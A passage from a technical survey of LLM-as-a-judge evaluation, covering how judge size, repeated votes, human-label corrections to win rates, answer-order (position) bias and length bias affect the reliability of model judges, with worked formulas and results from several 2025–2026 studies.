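Several of these models already have successors. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, published in September, tested 21 judges with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters on pairs from 17 sources. These are the agreement rates for some of them on held-out pairs from the same three test sets:

| Judge | JudgeBench (154 pairs) | MT-Bench (783) | RewardBench (1,120) |
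|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.9% | 66.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.6% | 55.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 88.3% | 62.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 81.2% | 54.8% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.4% | 70.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.9% | 69.5% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% |

These rates aren't comparable with Norman and colleagues' figures, because the pairs and prompts differ. In the table, a 27-billion-parameter model gets nine in ten JudgeBench pairs right, with a margin of error of about five points, so a developer no longer needs a very large model to check correctness.

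The MT-Bench column runs almost in the opposite order, but it may partly reflect how readily each judge picks a winner rather than calling a tie. Cao and colleagues left out pairs that people called ties, but the judges could still declare one, and a tie probably counted as a miss. Some judges also scored far below 50% on other two-way sources (Qwen 3.5 4B got 33.7% on summaries), which is hard to explain by poor judgment alone.

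Cao and colleagues mainly studied why judges disagree. They asked each judge to pick an overall winner and to say which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, when 19 judges compared two home-workout plans, all 19 rated the second more specific and 18 rated the first more insightful, but they weighted these differences differently and split 8 to 11 on the winner. Judges that chose different winners agreed less often about factual accuracy, only 64.2% of the time.

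On open-ended questions, then, choosing a judge partly means choosing which qualities count most in an answer, and a developer can change those through the prompt. Listing six criteria raised Qwen 3.5 27B's average agreement with the reference labels from 70.8% to 73.3%. Cao and colleagues picked the six using about 2,000 labelled pairs per source, so a developer who guesses at the criteria may gain less. Combining the answers to all 87 attribute questions, with weights fitted to the labels, gave 74.3%. But on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is correct, the same model's own verdicts agreed with the labels 88.3% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the weighted answers.

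### When a bigger model helps

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of judgments:

| Test set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: 419 pairs built to mislead a judge | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena: 1,997 user votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
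| PandaLM: 894 general pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict: 200 technical answers, graded on three levels | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Larger models did better on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena, but size made no clear difference on the other two. Most of the LLMBar gain came between 1.7B and 4B, with the 4B model already reaching 61.7%. After adjustment for the number of comparisons, only the gains from 1.7B to 4B on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena were statistically significant. But Yang and colleagues compared only neighbouring sizes, so they could have missed a gradual improvement from 4B to 32B. They also compared four successive releases of MiniMax M2 and found no reliable improvement from one to the next.

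Qwen3 dates from 2025, but the newer Qwen 3.5 family shows a similar curve in Cao and colleagues' JudgeBench results. Agreement is 48% at 0.8B, 56% at 2B, 81% at 4B and 88% at 27B. The 122B and 397B versions do no better than the 27B, possibly because they use only 10 and 17 billion parameters for each token.

Very small judges can be good enough for narrow tasks. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual answers in list form, compared a 120B judge with smaller Qwen 3.5 models on 9,045 answers. Even the 4B judge's scores were typically within 0.02 of the 120B judge's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking a list of facts is much easier than comparing two essays, and a developer who only needs to check facts can save a lot of money by using a small judge.

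### Repeated votes and panels

A judge that is cheap to run can vote several times on each pair of answers, and the majority decides. If each vote is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. But runs of the same model tend to share mistakes, because a misunderstanding of the question affects every run.

Yang and colleagues model this by giving each question its own probability q that a vote on it is correct. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution whose average is the single-vote accuracy p:

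q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here ρ is the correlation between errors, 0 if they are independent and 1 if all votes on a question are always the same. The accuracy of K votes is the average probability that more than half of them are correct. For three votes this simplifies to

p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

With p = 0.7, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the gain from 8.4 points to 0.4. At 0.95 the gain all but disappears.

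On LLMBar, the measured correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's. The formula predicted the accuracy of these juries with a typical error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points if the votes are assumed to be independent. Qwen3 1.7B had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. This rise is probably noise, since it amounts to eight questions out of 419. Because the model was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43.

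Mixing different models should make their errors less alike, but the benefit so far looks small. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. *OSReward* (2026) compared 27 judges on records of AI agents operating computers. Agreement between judges (kappa) averaged 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families, and the same cases were hard for the best judges from different families. The best open judges performed nearly as well as the best closed ones, so a panel drawn from both would also share many errors.

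A panel of unequal judges can also be less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 65%, the majority is right only 83% of the time, even if their errors are independent. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) took the majority verdict of Qwen3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on about 280,000 answers. All three agreed on only about 22% of them, and each pair agreed on 36% to 53%. With so much disagreement, the two small models may often have outvoted the large one. Money for extra votes is usually better spent on a stronger judge or on human labels.

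### Testing a judge on the task itself

Public test sets are good for drawing up a shortlist of judges, but the final choice needs human labels on the developer's own material. *PLawBench* (2026) describes a simple pilot for choosing the judge in its test of legal work. Three legal experts graded the answers to at least 10% of the questions from each area of law, and the team chose the candidate judge whose scores correlated best with the experts' scores.

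A pilot can rule out a bad judge more easily than it can show which of two good ones is better. If two judges give different verdicts on a fifth of the items, 200 human labels leave a standard error of about three points on the difference between their agreement rates. Even a consistent judge needs to be checked against human labels. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) warns that stable scores from an open judge don't show that people would agree with them. For example, when Norman and colleagues repeated a run, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts and was the most consistent judge they checked, yet it was close to the bottom on JudgeBench.

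Developers can estimate a judge's reliability with fewer human labels by choosing carefully which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 random samples and has several other models score every item. People then label the sample on which the judge's correlation with those models is closest to its correlation with them on the full set. Across 15 datasets, this cut the number of labels needed by 32.5%.

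### Correcting a win rate with human labels

The same labels can correct the judge's results. *Sensitivity* is the judge's agreement rate on pairs where people prefer the tested model's answer, and *specificity* is its agreement rate on pairs where they prefer the reference model's. If the true win rate is θ, the judge will report on average

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

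θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 gives the tested model a win rate of 55%. The corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.50. To check this, take 100 pairs of which the tested model truly wins 50. The judge correctly counts 40 of those as wins (0.8 × 50) and wrongly counts 15 of the other 50 as wins (0.3 × 50), for a total of 55, so the apparent lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

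The formula comes from medical screening, where it dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to judges and worked out the uncertainty. Write q₁ for sensitivity, q₀ for specificity, n for the number of judged pairs, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of human-labelled pairs that the tested model and the reference model won. The standard error is then approximately

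√[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

In the example, with 805 judged pairs and 200 human labels split evenly, this comes to 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Counting only the 200 human verdicts gives a narrower interval, about 43% to 57%. The correction removes the bias, but here the judge adds no information beyond the human labels.

Lee and colleagues show when it does. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true win rate is near 50%, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited judged pairs. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena votes met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval's easier questions, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it. Correcting GPT-4.1-mini's win rates for six models on Chatbot Arena reduced the bias for all six. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points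 wide and contained the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The correction can also mislead if a judge is better at assessing one model's answers than another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 0 means guessing) was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 points behind. The 95% intervals for both estimates excluded the true difference.

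An alternative called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels on a model's own answers and adjusts them by how the judge's average on all that model's answers differs from its average on the labelled ones:

estimate = human average on labelled items + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on labelled items)

The method chooses λ to minimise the variance of its estimate. When the judge is poor, λ falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In the biology case, the method put Gemma 3 ahead by 13.7 points, which is the right direction but too large a lead.

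Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because PPI-type methods become biased when the labelled items are easier or harder than the rest. Fiedler objects that the older formula goes wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models. Both problems largely disappear if people label a random sample of each model's answers to the actual test questions. PPI++ is the better choice for a developer who can collect those labels. The older formula suits a judge that scores successive batches from one model, where the judge's error rates estimated from old labels may still hold even though the share of good answers changes.

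### What a report of judged results should state

Norman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and Fiedler each propose a checklist. Together they ask for the following:

- The exact judge, prompt and decoding settings, the test questions and, for a win rate, the reference model.
- The number of valid verdicts and the treatment of ties and unreadable replies.
- Kappa along with raw agreement, ideally on both a preference test and a correctness test, and the results of checks on answer order and length.
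- Whether the win rates are raw or corrected. If corrected, the formula, the number of human labels, whose answers people labelled, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model.
- Confidence intervals, with the sources of uncertainty they cover, and tests that compare models on the same questions.
- For a panel or repeated votes, the correlation between errors as well as the number of votes.

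Unreadable replies complicated a result from Yang and colleagues, who had pairs of judges debate their verdicts on LLMBar. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the last, but their program had recorded any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for the first answer and hadn't logged how often this happened. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

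If Youden's J is low or differs clearly between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

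## FairEval: testing whether answer order changes the verdict

A pairwise judge reads one answer before the other. The order has no bearing on quality, so swapping the answers should never change which one wins. If it does, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, and a developer can detect this without human labels. Wang and colleagues built FairEval around this test, and both GPT-4 and ChatGPT often failed it. Recent estimates of the problem range from negligible to half of all verdicts, mainly because researchers measure it in different ways and on different pairs of answers.

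### The swap test

Wang and colleagues took the answers that Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT and Alpaca-13B gave to the 80 Vicuna questions. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each compared Vicuna's answers with ChatGPT's and with Alpaca's, once with Vicuna's answer first and once with it second. They used the Vicuna team's prompt, which asks for scores before the explanation and tells the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment.

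The scores make each verdict a win, tie or loss for Vicuna. The *conflict rate*, which later papers call the flip rate, is the share of questions on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places:

conflict rate = questions with different verdicts in the two orders / all questions

| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Conflict rate |
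|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

As judges, GPT-4 favoured the first answer and ChatGPT favoured the second. With ChatGPT as judge, changing only the order of the answers moved Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT from 2.5% to 82.5%, so a developer could have reported either a loss or a win for Vicuna by choosing the order.

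Win rates can understate how often answer order changes the verdict. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 41 wins over ChatGPT in one order and 19 in the other, a difference of 22, but its verdict changed on 37 questions. Against Alpaca, Vicuna's win rate was the same in both orders, although four verdicts changed.

Averaged over the two orders, Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT is 37.5% with GPT-4 as judge and 42.5% with ChatGPT as judge. The two figures are fairly close, but the second contains little information because ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both orders on only 14 of the 80 questions.

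### Why close pairs flip most

Suppose a judge thinks Vicuna's answer is better by d points, and being first is worth b extra points. Vicuna then leads by d + b when its answer is first and by d − b when it is second. The winner changes only if b is larger than d. A one-point bonus can reverse a half-point lead but not a three-point one. (For a judge that favours the second answer, b is negative, and the same argument applies to its size.)

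FairEval's results fit this explanation. GPT-4's conflict rate was 46.3% when Vicuna faced ChatGPT, a close rival, and 5.0% when it faced the much weaker Alpaca. Wang and colleagues also grouped the questions by the gap between the two scores. GPT-4's verdicts often changed when the gap was one point or less, and were fairly stable when it was three points or more.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on a larger scale and also found that verdicts were more consistent when one model was clearly better. But part of that relationship results from how they measured quality, because they used a model's win rate and counted a flipped verdict as half a win for each side. If a judge flips on 60% of the questions, the win rate must fall between 30% and 70%, so the two models will look close in quality even if they aren't.

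Similar wording doesn't seem to explain the flips. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, after making the summaries nearly equal in length. The judges had to pick a winner, and their verdicts flipped on 24% to 53% of pairs. The pairs that flipped were barely more alike than the others, with an average text similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 (1 would mean identical). However, two summaries can be worded differently and still be equally good.

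### Four remedies

Wang and colleagues proposed four changes, each added to the ones before it.

FairEval's new prompt requires the explanation before the scores. A language model writes its reply from start to finish, so an explanation that comes after the scores can't influence them.

FairEval runs the judge k times at temperature 1 and averages its scores. Wang and colleagues mostly used k = 3, because more samples didn't improve ChatGPT's judgments much.

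**Both orders.** The judge runs k times with each answer first, and an answer's final score is the average over all 2k runs:

final score = (sum of its k scores when first + sum of its k scores when second) / 2k

The average lead is then ((d + b) + (d − b)) / 2 = d. The bonus cancels out as long as it is the same size in both orders.

**Human help on uncertain cases.** Each of the 2k runs gives a win, tie or loss for the first model's answer. The program measures how mixed these results are by their entropy:

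H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of runs with each result. Entropy is 0 if all the runs agree and about 1.10 if wins, ties and losses are equally common. People then label the 20% of questions with the highest entropy, and their majority verdict replaces the judge's.

Here is a case with k = 3, where r1 and r2 are the two answers:

| Order | Score for r1 | Score for r2 | Result for r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
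| r1 first | 9 | 8 | Win |
| r1 first | 9 | 8 | Win |
| r1 first | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| r1 second | 8 | 7 | Win |
| r1 second | 8 | 7 | Win |
| r1 second | 7 | 9 | Loss |

r1 averages 49/6 = 8.17 and r2 averages 47/6 = 7.83, so r1 wins by a third of a point. Its average lead is 0.67 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. In the notation above, d and b are both 0.33, so being first adds as much to r1's lead as the difference in quality does.

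The six results are four wins, one tie and one loss. Their entropy is

−(4/6 × ln 4/6 + 1/6 × ln 1/6 + 1/6 × ln 1/6) = 0.87

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This is high on a scale that ends at 1.10, so the question would probably go to a person.

Entropy is an imperfect measure of position bias because it depends on how mixed the verdicts are, not on which answer order produced them. If the judge picked the first answer in all six runs, r1 would have three wins and three losses. Position alone would have decided every verdict, yet the entropy would be only 0.69, lower than in the worked case. If the judge gave the same wrong verdict in all six runs, the entropy would be 0 and the question would never be sent to a person.

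### Did the remedies work?

FairEval compared each method's verdicts with the three researchers' majority label, which rated each of Vicuna's answers as a win, tie or loss against ChatGPT's. The table shows how often each method matched that label, with kappa in brackets.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.7% (0.24) | 44.4% (0.06) |
| Reasons first, one sample | 56.5% (0.29) | 52.6% (0.23) |
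| Reasons first, three samples | 58.7% (0.30) | 53.2% (0.24) |
| Reasons first, six samples | 60.9% (0.33) | 55.6% (0.27) |
| Reasons first, three samples in each order | 62.5% (0.37) | 58.7% (0.31) |
| The same, with human labels for 20% | 73.8% (0.56) | 71.3% (0.52) |
| Average human annotator | 71.7% (0.54) | 71.7% (0.54) |

Every step improves the result, but 80 questions is a small sample. GPT-4's 62.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. Its gain of 9.8 points over the original prompt amounts to eight questions, which would be convincing if the remedies had corrected eight verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. If they had corrected 14 and made six wrong, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

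The evidence that swapping improves accuracy is weaker still. The fair comparison is between six samples without systematic swapping and three samples in each order, since both take six runs. Systematic swapping raised accuracy by 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, a difference of between one and three questions. Most of the overall improvement came from the new prompt and the extra samples.

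The evidence that the new prompt made verdicts more stable is stronger. Giving reasons first and averaging three samples cut ChatGPT's conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%, a difference of 38 questions. Wang and colleagues also tried asking ChatGPT to name the better answer, or "Same", without giving scores. That alone lowered the conflict rate to 50.0%, and adding reasons and extra samples lowered it to 42.5%.

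The jump to 73.8% with human help is partly automatic, because the added human labels are the same ones Wang and colleagues used to score the method. Without that help, GPT-4 was right on 50 of the 80 questions. Replacing its verdicts on 16 random questions with the human labels would correct about six errors, bringing the total to 56, or 70%. Choosing the 16 questions by entropy brought it to 59, about three more than random choice would, so most of the gain didn't depend on how the questions were chosen.

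The human average of 71.7% isn't a fair benchmark either, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. Three people choosing at random among win, tie and loss would each match their own majority about 63% of the time, compared with 33% for a judge choosing at random.

The annotators' scores also show how much they disagreed. On each question, all three annotators match the final label if they all agree, two match if two agree, and one matches if they split three ways. The published scores add up to 172 matches out of 240, which means that a pair of annotators agreed, on average, on only 43% to 58% of the questions. Labels this inconsistent are too weak to support the claim that a judge has reached human accuracy.

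### Flip rate and net preference

Later measurements are easier to compare after separating two quantities. Let F be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and S the share on which it picks the second in both. If the judge must choose a winner, then

flip rate = F + S

net preference for the first answer = F − S

Zarei and colleagues report both F and S. They also tested two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the two summaries. These are their results for the two open judges:

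| Judge | Layout | F | S | Flip rate | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | 51.3 points for first |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries first | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 18.3 points for second |
| GPT-oss 120B | Article first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 13.3 points for first |
| GPT-oss 120B | Summaries first | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 1.0 point for second |

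In the last row, swapping the order of the answers changes nearly a quarter of GPT-oss 120B's verdicts, but the changes almost cancel out. A researcher who looked only at net preference would conclude that the model had no position bias.

Net preference distorts a win rate if one model's answers always come first. Randomising the order fixes that, but it doesn't help with flips, which make individual verdicts unreliable. A developer can therefore tolerate many flips when ranking two models, but not when using single verdicts to choose training examples.

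The table also shows that a judge's preferred position can change with the prompt's layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary when the article came first and the second when the article came last. The judge favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout that Zarei and colleagues tried.

The preference can change with the task too. Shi and colleagues measured it with a score called preference fairness, which is positive when the judge prefers the second answer and negative when it prefers the first. GPT-4 slightly preferred the second answer on MT-Bench (0.02) but preferred the first on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks (−0.13). A developer therefore needs to measure position bias with the prompt and the kind of material that the judge will see.

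### How large the bias is now

The lowest recent estimate of position bias comes from Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with Shi and colleagues' paper. Soumik showed five judges 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. Net preference was at most 0.04 for every judge, or two pairs out of 50, and Soumik calls the bias negligible.

| Study | What the judges compared | Measure | Result |
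|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Identical answers, ties allowed | Net preference | At most 0.04 |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench answers | Distance of the first answer's win rate from 50% | 0.002 to 0.192 |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench answers | Flip rate | 3.5% to 18.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | LLMBar's misleading pairs | Flip rate | 11.7% to 14.7% for MiniMax models, 32.0% for Qwen3 1.7B |
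| Shi and colleagues | MT-Bench answers | Flip rate | 18% to 43% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of similar length, no ties | Flip rate | 24% to 53% |

Soumik's result is compatible with the others, because a judge can easily recognize identical texts and call a tie. When answers differ, the judge has to weigh their strengths, and position has more chance to affect the verdict. In Norman and colleagues' study, two of Soumik's judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, flipped on 7.7% and 12.2% of MT-Bench pairs, and on more than a fifth of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Soumik also distinguishes a judge's preference for a position from its sensitivity to order, and expects swapping to help judges that often reverse themselves.

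Norman and colleagues' first measure, the distance of the first answer's win rate from 50%, should be interpreted with care. With no ties, the win rate over both orders is 0.5 + (F − S)/2, so the distance can't be more than half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of pairs, so its distance should be at most 0.095, but the published figure is 0.192. The treatment of ties may explain this. If a tie counts as a failure by the first answer to win, a judge with no order bias that declares ties a fifth of the time would score 0.10. The flip rates are therefore safer to interpret than the first measure's range of 0.002 to 0.192.

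Some of the difference between GPT-4's 46.3% flip rate in FairEval and the 2026 flip rates comes from the test, not just from better judges. Shi and colleagues found a flip rate of about 20% for Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, while Norman and colleagues found 7.7% for the same model on the same questions, using different pairs of answers. GPT-oss 120B flipped on 5.2% of Norman and colleagues' MT-Bench pairs but on about 24% of Zarei and colleagues' summaries, which were much closer in quality.

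Still, stronger judges flip less often on the same test. In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had flip rates below 4% on MT-Bench and close to 2% on JudgeBench. Most other judges flipped more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the median flip rate rose from 9% to 17%. This makes sense if a strong judge can tell which answer is correct, because it then sees a large gap between the answers even when other judges find the question hard.

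Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges on LLMBar. This is partly arithmetic, because each LLMBar pair has one better answer, and a judge that reverses its choice is right in only one of the two orders. MiniMax M2.7 flipped on 14.7% of pairs, so its average accuracy over both orders was at most about 93%.

The bias can be severe even in recent small or cheap models. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives counts for three judges of summaries. Among the pairs where swapping the order exposed a problem, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first only once. For the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

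### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

Developers often check a judge's consistency by rerunning the same prompts, which doesn't reveal position bias because the answers stay in the same order. A judge that always picked the first answer would pass this test, even though its choice would change every time the answers were swapped.

Shi and colleagues found a judge close to this extreme. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common verdict in 90% of repeated runs, but it chose the same answer in both orders only 23% of the time. When swapping the answers changed its choice, it nearly always favoured whichever came second.

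Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability (agreement between repeated runs, corrected for chance) and flip rates for 17 judges. The table shows results for six open judges on MT-Bench, with flip rates on JudgeBench for comparison.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
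| GPT-oss 120B | 0.947 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.916 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 flip about equally often on MT-Bench, but probably for different reasons. Qwen's individual runs matched its majority verdict 99.5% of the time, so two runs in the same order disagreed on at most about 1% of pairs. Almost all its flips must therefore come from changing the answer order. MiniMax's runs matched its majority verdict 94.3% of the time. With three runs per pair, that means any two runs in the same order disagreed on about 11% of pairs. More than half of its 18.1% flip rate could therefore be random, which also fits its low net bias of 0.020.

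Repeating the prompt would reduce MiniMax's random errors but would do almost nothing for Qwen, which needs to judge each pair in both orders. A developer can distinguish random errors from order effects by running each pair twice in one order and once in the other. If the verdict changes much more often after a swap than after a repeat, order is the cause.

### Handling answer order in practice

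Randomising the order is free. Judging every pair in both orders costs twice as much, and it isn't always the best use of the money. Suppose a developer can afford N verdicts and the true win rate is near 50%. If each verdict is on a different question in random order, the variance of the measured win rate is about

0.25 / N

If the developer instead judges N/2 questions in both orders, it is about

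0.5 × (1 − f) / N

where f is the flip rate. The second is smaller only if f is above 0.5. A developer with plenty of questions should therefore usually add new ones rather than repeat old ones in reverse. If the question set is fixed, or if individual verdicts matter, both orders are worth the cost.

When the two orders give different verdicts, many evaluators call the result a tie. Soumik found that this rule raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the judge, but lowered it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. MT-Bench includes pairs that people called ties, so some of the new ties are correct. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error, whereas a judge whose verdict flips with the order would have been right half the time. When one answer must be correct, averaging scores over both orders, as in FairEval, is a better choice because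 it usually still picks a winner.

Wang and colleagues' advice to ask for reasons first has mixed support. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs under the simple swap rule. Prompting it for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria cut this to 12.5%, mainly because its verdicts differed less often between the two orders. Agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

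But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judging without written reasoning always reduced the mean squared difference between judgments in the two orders, even where it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so reasoning seems to have produced more extreme reversals. Perhaps writing an argument for one answer makes a judge commit to it more strongly, whether or not the argument is good.

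Letting the judge call a tie doesn't reliably help on its own either. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to a simple request for the better summary, and disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. They also counted it as disagreement when the judge picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. But DeepSeek-V3.1 called a tie only once in 1,200 pairs with the article first, and its disagreement still rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so mentioning a tie had changed how it chose between the summaries.

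The tie option worked much better when the judge rated the summaries on four separate criteria and wrote an analysis of each before choosing. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without a tie option or written analysis. For GPT-oss 120B with the article first, the analysis alone raised disagreement from 32.8% to 40.9%, but adding the tie option lowered it to 11.4%.

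Much of this consistency came from ties. GPT-oss 120B picked the same winner in both orders 67% of the time without the two changes and 25% of the time with them. With the changes, most of its other verdicts were ties in both orders. Those ties may be correct, since the summaries were close in length and probably in quality, but Zarei and colleagues collected no human verdicts to check them against.

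## Preferences for length and formatting

A preference for longer answers is harder to assess than position bias, because a longer answer may be better, and people often prefer longer answers too. In AlpacaFarm, human raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and simulated raters chose it 64% of the time. For answers with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. Dubois and colleagues saw this similarity as a good sign because they wanted a simulator that shared people's preferences.

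Training on either human or simulated labels made answers longer. SFT 10k, the starting model, averaged 278 characters. Best-of-16 sampling roughly doubled this, to 565 characters with human labels and 571 with simulated ones. PPO's answers averaged 683 characters after 40 steps on human labels and 638 after 20 steps on simulated labels. By step 80, the average had fallen to 624 with human labels and risen to 863 with simulated ones. Perhaps the simulated raters kept favoring longer answers after people had stopped, but the two runs also used different penalties for drifting from the starting model.

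Reward models can also learn to prefer longer answers. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced much of the improvement from training on human feedback. But longer answers don't always win comparisons. In AlpacaFarm, untuned LLaMA-7B wrote the longest answers, averaging 951 characters, and had the lowest win rate.

### Why a longer answer wins

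Suppose a model answers the leap-year question correctly in one sentence, and a second model writes more. The extra text could help it win in three ways:

- **It adds content.** The longer answer explains that 1900 was not a leap year but 2000 was. A judge that prefers it for this reason is doing its job.
- **It pleases people.** The longer answer has a friendly opening and repeats its main point at the end. It contains no more information, but readers like it better. A judge that agrees with them predicts human preferences correctly, although a developer may not want to reward the extra words.
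- **It pleases only the judge.** Readers are indifferent to the repetition or find it annoying, and the judge still prefers it.

Length bias covers the last two cases, and both people and models can have it. To tell the three cases apart, an evaluator has to hold the content fixed and also ask people to judge the same pairs. Most studies do only one of these.

*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports that model judges preferred longer responses by 17.3 points and people by 12.9. The judges' preference therefore exceeded people's by only 4.4 points. The other 12.9 could reflect better content in the longer responses, a liking for length, or both.

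### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval originally made no correction for length, because people and judges had similar preferences in the data its developers had examined. To add one, Dubois and colleagues estimated in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(L / s) + ψ × γ)

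The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ, the tested model's general lead over the reference model.
- L, the tested answer's length minus the reference answer's, and s, the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so each extra sentence counts for less. φ measures how much length affects the verdict.
- γ, the difficulty of the question for the reference model, and ψ, which measures how much this difficulty affects the comparison.

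Dubois and colleagues estimated γ from all the models together and then fitted θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a model didn't change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they removed the length term by setting L to zero and averaged the predictions over all the questions.

For example, suppose a model is no better than the reference (θ = 0 and ψ = 0), its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. Since tanh(1) is 0.76 and logistic(0.76) is 0.68, its raw win rate is 68%. If the answers were equally long, the regression would predict logistic(0), or 50%.

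Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for either concise or detailed answers and compared them with its ordinary ones. The raw win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones. Length control narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The concise answers may still have scored below 50% because they left out something useful, or because the correction was incomplete.

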